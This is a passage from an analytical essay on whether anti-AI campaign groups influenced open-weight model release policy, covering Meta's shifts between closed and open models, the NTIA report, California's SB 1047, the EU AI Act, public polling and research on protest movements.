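The two commercial points are connected, because if only a company with huge data centres can run a model, a free copy mainly helps Meta's rivals. Zuckerberg had an obvious reason to stress this to investors and to stress safety in a public manifesto, so we can't be sure from either what he really thought. But he didn't mention protests in his answer, and he presented the safety concern as being about future systems.

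Meta's spending explains the timing of Zuckerberg's statement better than the protest does. *Life After Llama* recounts that critics accused Meta of training Llama 4 on the answers to benchmark tests. In June 2025 the company spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI, made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer, and offered some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Zuckerberg published his statement the following month. After spending so much to catch up, Meta had a strong reason to stop giving the results away. A commentary published by Advisor Perspectives (2025) also described the statement as a business pivot that Zuckerberg had presented in the language of safety.

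Pressure from the federal government doesn't explain it either. A week earlier, the Trump administration had published an AI Action Plan that encouraged open-weight models and left developers to decide whether to release them.

### Closed, then partly open again

Meta launched its next major model, Muse Spark, as a closed model on 8 April 2026, through its own app and website. However, Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) reported that the company planned to release a version under an open-source licence later.

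On the same day, Meta revised its rules for deciding whether a model is safe to deploy. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) says the rules apply equally to models with public weights, models behind an API and fully closed models. They cover chemical and biological weapons, hacking and, for the first time, loss of control. Testers examine each model with and without its safeguards, and the results without safeguards matter more for models whose weights can be downloaded.

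Meta now has tests and thresholds, which on paper go further than the protesters' vague demand to take AI risks seriously. But Meta had a reason besides the protests to write them, because it was one of the companies that promised governments at the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul that they would publish safety frameworks.

Approval to host a model under these rules doesn't automatically extend to publishing its weights. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found the remaining risks acceptable for deployment within Meta AI, the company's own assistant. Automated systems can monitor live traffic there for problems that the testers missed, which they can't do on private copies.

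Zuckerberg returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with a 6,500-word essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. Meta published a small model, Muse Glimmer, the same day and promised the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said he worried more about centralisation than about any of the specific risks others were discussing.

In the essay, he mainly argues that people with competing interests keep one another in check. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person could win in court while being wrong, but if everybody had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. He applies the same reasoning to hacking, arguing that widely available models would help defenders secure every system. He is less sure about biology, where he wants developers to keep working to reduce the risk and governments to control dangerous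 materials. He would change strategy if harmful examples began to appear, though that would be too late for weights already published.

Meta has accepted that losing control of AI, the danger the campaign groups now care about most, is a problem, but it has rejected their answer. Zuckerberg's essay discusses the danger at length, whereas in 2023 Yann LeCun, then the company's best-known voice on the subject, dismissed it. But Zuckerberg expects any laboratory to fall behind if it doesn't let its AI spend substantial computing power on improving itself, and he wants Meta to have enough capacity to compete. ControlAI would make this kind of self-improvement illegal. The essay names no campaign group, and its complaint that discussion of AI is "so filled with doom" is about other developers.

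He also gave Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to check each release against them. He reasoned that no one, including him, should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. This could prove a real constraint, but it also applies to closed models, and he wrote nothing connecting it to the protests.

Meta was still undecided about individual models that autumn. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that the company wouldn't say whether it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3. On 15 October, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. According to *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026), Meta says the model received extra safety training and met the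 company's internal risk thresholds. For a downloadable model, the thresholds matter more than the extra training, provided that Meta tested the model as a determined attacker would use it.

Meta did not release the weights of a stronger model, Muse Wonder. Wang said Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Meta hasn't published performance data for Muse Wonder, so outsiders can't judge how far security required the decision.

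Under the resulting policy, Meta withholds the weights of its best model and publishes those of a weaker one. The protesters would presumably have welcomed the withholding, but they had asked Meta to stop publishing weights altogether. The weaker model, Muse Spark Open, is also far more capable than Llama 2, the model they were protesting about.

### Why Meta went back to publishing

Competition explains most of the return to open weights. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) notes that Meta had struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which keep their best models closed. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) argues that Meta was trying to regain momentum, reassure investors and give politicians a reason to support it.

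Meta also had little American competition in open weights. Without Muse Spark Open and Beam, a new model from the American company Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one, according to Lambert (2026) in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*. Meta could therefore lead the American field with a model well short of the frontier.

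Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. For that model, this resolved the complaint about restrictive terms that Elmore had removed from her list of demands. There is no sign that Meta was responding to the protesters, and European law gave it a separate incentive because developers who use such licences can avoid some paperwork.

OpenAI's record is even weaker evidence that the campaigns had an effect. Stop AI blockaded its offices repeatedly from 2024, and in August 2025 the company published gpt-oss-120b, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. The blockaders wanted OpenAI to shut down, so the release was hardly a response to them, but their pressure didn't make the company more cautious about releasing weights.

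### Washington decided to wait

In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden asked for advice about models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department, responded with a report in July 2024. The agency recommended that the government monitor the models and keep the option of restricting them later.

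NTIA's main reason was that it had too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were appropriate then or that they never would be. It reached this view by applying the test of marginal risk, which many defenders of open weights prefer. It also thought a ban would make evidence harder to collect, because researchers and regulators would have fewer models to study. It admitted that the government couldn't yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them.

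NTIA proposed that officials list specific risks and, for each one, choose an indicator to watch, a threshold and a set of possible responses. If an indicator crossed its threshold, the government would consider acting. The possible responses ranged from making hosting sites remove certain weights to preventing any public access to a model, even through an API. NTIA wanted significant evidence of risk before the government did anything so drastic.

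It was sceptical of thresholds based on size. The executive order had defined the models of concern partly as those with tens of billions of parameters. Within months Meta released Llama 3 8B, which was too small to meet that definition but beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks. Some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of parameters.

NTIA agreed with the campaigners that a capability may be impossible to remove once it appears in an open-weight model, and wrote that restrictions work best before then. It proposed watching closed models for early signs of danger, and called the time between a closed model gaining a capability and an open one matching it the "policymaking runway". NTIA disagreed with Elmore about the burden of proof. Elmore wanted developers to show that a model was safe before they released it, whereas NTIA wanted the government to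 show that a release was dangerous before restricting it.

NTIA's plan was reasonable if officials would have enough time to act. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 put that time at between three and ten months, in which officials would have to notice the danger, agree on what it meant and get a rule into force. They would also need international agreement for the rule to have much effect, as NTIA said.

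It is unclear whether any of the four campaign groups sent comments to NTIA. If any did, they didn't persuade the agency to adopt their standard of proof.

### California's vetoed bill

California came closer to passing a law. Senate Bill 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. It would have required their developers to take precautions against mass casualties and similar disasters, and to be able to shut the models down. The bill would not have covered Llama 3.1 405B.

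Supporters of open weights objected to the shutdown requirement in California's SB 1047, arguing that nobody can shut down a published model. State Senator Scott Wiener amended the bill so that the requirement applied only to copies the developer controlled. The amended bill would have let developers publish weights but still required them to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic misuse. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it did not cover smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

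The bill's official sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Project Action and Encode Justice. If Newsom had signed it, they would have deserved most of the credit, whatever help the pause and stop groups gave. The amendment also shows how strong the opposing lobby was, since Wiener gave up control over published copies to try to save the rest of the bill.

### Policy since 2025

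President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the Action Plan that July treated open-weight models as an American asset. By May 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he was considering government oversight of new models, after regulating AI lightly at first to beat China.

New capabilities are a more likely cause of that rethink than the marches in London and San Francisco. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) reports that in April Anthropic gave only vetted partners access to Claude Mythos because the model could find and exploit flaws in widely used software. The federal proposals that followed differed on whether review before release should be voluntary or compulsory, and whether states should keep the power to regulate AI. The voluntary programme that emerged by August apparently left out open-weight models.

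The European Union has gone further towards treating open and closed frontier models alike. Its AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but Kitson notes that the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the threshold at which ControlAI would require a training licence. The Act came into force in August 2024, two months before ControlAI published "A Narrow Path".

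ControlAI has campaigned on foundation models, which the EU AI Act covers, and may have added some pressure. But the European Parliament had already voted to regulate those models in June 2023, a month after PauseAI was founded. The Act also doesn't ban publishing weights. Developers of the riskiest models must assess and reduce the dangers, and they have to work out for themselves how to do that for copies they can't control.

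### What ControlAI's supporters endorsed

ControlAI has the best figures of any group for political support. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its campaign statement, which says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security and calls for the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. The statement doesn't call for a ban on publishing weights, or explicitly for the worldwide ban on superintelligence that ControlAI now demands, so a signatory could want only licensing.

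ControlAI reports that it has helped people in the United States send more than 195,000 messages urging elected officials to support a law against developing superintelligence. If all of them had gone to Congress, each member would have received about 365. The messages show that ControlAI can mobilise people, but they don't show whether any legislator agreed to support such a law.

The same caution applies to the numbers of briefings and meetings that ControlAI and PauseAI US report, because they measure the groups' own activity. A bill that used a group's wording, or a legislator who credited a briefing with changing their mind, would be better evidence of influence, but neither seems to exist for weight release.

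### Polls about publishing powerful models

Only a few polls have asked about weight release. The clearest is reported in the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*. YouGov surveyed 1,118 American voters online for the institute between 2 and 6 September 2023, with a margin of error of 3.2 points. The poll found that 47% opposed open-sourcing powerful AI models, 23% supported it, and 30% did neither.

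The institute published these results on 13 September, sixteen days before the protest outside Meta, so Elmore's group can't have created the opposition. At most, the protesters drew attention to a view that many voters already held, or would express when asked.

The institute says it simplified the question because most people wouldn't know what model weights are, but its announcement doesn't give the exact wording. The wording matters a great deal because the subject is so unfamiliar. People who hear that companies might give "powerful AI" to everyone will probably think of criminals, while people who hear about free tools for hospitals and universities may not. Many of the 47% had probably never considered the question before, so their opinions could change quickly.

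In the same poll, about 68% of voters thought that companies calling for strict safety controls were trying to do what was best for the public, and 31% thought they were acting out of self-interest. Defenders of open weights have built their case around the suspicion that closed developers warn about danger to protect their business, but that suspicion hadn't persuaded most voters by 2023.

The institute polled voters on the subject again in late June 2024. TIME described the results as a sign that voters may be broadly sceptical of letting companies release the "source code" of powerful models. Source code is different from weights, so it is unclear what respondents had in mind. TIME also describes the institute as an advocate of "a more cautious path" in AI, so a similar poll from another organisation would be useful.

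The AI Policy Institute (2025) presented both sides when it asked in January 2025 whether Congress should make it illegal to export powerful models to China and other potential adversaries. Respondents read that terrorists could use such models in cyber and biological attacks, but also that the ban would favour large companies over small ones and would be hard to enforce without threatening open-source AI. The question was only about exports, though, and someone could oppose exports to China while being happy for Americans to download the same model.

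### Polls about regulation or a pause

Support for regulating AI in general is much higher, but campaigners shouldn't quote it as support for restricting weights. In the same January 2025 poll, which the institute ran for the news site Transformer, 73% of Americans favoured compulsory safety measures and approval by a government board before deployment. Only 7% preferred no regulation, according to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. Gallup found that 80% of American adults would keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while 9% would put speed first.

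A later question comes slightly closer to weight release. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports that 68% supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before companies could "widely" release them, including 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats. Wide release covers both downloadable weights and a new version of ChatGPT, and supporters may be content with any release that passes the review.

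People who know more about AI seem to support regulation more strongly. In its October 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that people who scored well on questions about AI called more strongly for heavily regulated development. People who used AI often or worked in technology also supported regulation but were more open to involving the companies. The institute is PauseAI's largest funder, so it has an interest in the result. A survey taken at one time also can't show whether learning about AI changed anyone's mind.

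In the spring of 2023, soon after the open letter that inspired PauseAI, YouGov found that 58% to 61% of Americans supported pausing some kinds of AI development, depending on the wording, and 19% to 23% opposed it. The letter may have influenced opinion, but Meindertsma didn't found PauseAI until that May, so the protests came too late to explain those numbers.

This is better news for the campaigners than it sounds, because a protest is probably most useful when the public already agrees but isn't paying attention. To show that their protests had worked, the campaigners would need to poll people with the same question about releasing weights before and after a campaign, preferably both in places where people had heard of it and in places where they hadn't.

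### Do protests and radical groups help?

Studies of other movements give some reason to think that protests can work. In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Andreas Madestam and colleagues examined the Tea Party rallies that American conservatives held on 15 April 2009. Rain kept people away from some rallies and not others, more or less at random, so the researchers could compare otherwise similar places. Republicans did better in the 2010 elections where the weather had been good and rally turnout higher. The researchers estimated that each additional protester added 7 to 14 Republican votes.

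The result doesn't apply well to the protest outside Meta. Even at 14 votes per protester, 25 protesters would have moved only 350 votes, and no one was standing for election. The Tea Party held hundreds of rallies on the same day, and attendees went on to organise locally for a major party. PauseAI US and ControlAI, which ask constituents to press their representatives, resemble that model more closely than a crowd outside an office.

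In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether a radical group makes a moderate one look better. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Participants who read about a faction with radical tactics, such as property destruction, became more supportive of a moderate faction in the same movement. A radical agenda without radical tactics didn't have this effect.

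Markus Ostarek and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). They studied Just Stop Oil, which Stop AI cites as a model. YouGov surveyed 1,415 British people before and after the group blocked the M25 motorway around London for several days in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental charity. Overall support for the charity rose by less than three percentage points. The United Nations climate conference opened the same week, which may account for some of the rise.

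By analogy, Stop AI's blockades could make PauseAI and ControlAI look reasonable. But most British people had heard of Friends of the Earth, which is half a century old, while few people anywhere could name a moderate group that campaigns against AI. Someone who reads about a blockade at OpenAI may not know that PauseAI expelled the organisers for wanting to break the law. The studies also measured support for an organisation, and a person can think better of PauseAI without having a view on whether Meta should release the weights of its next model.
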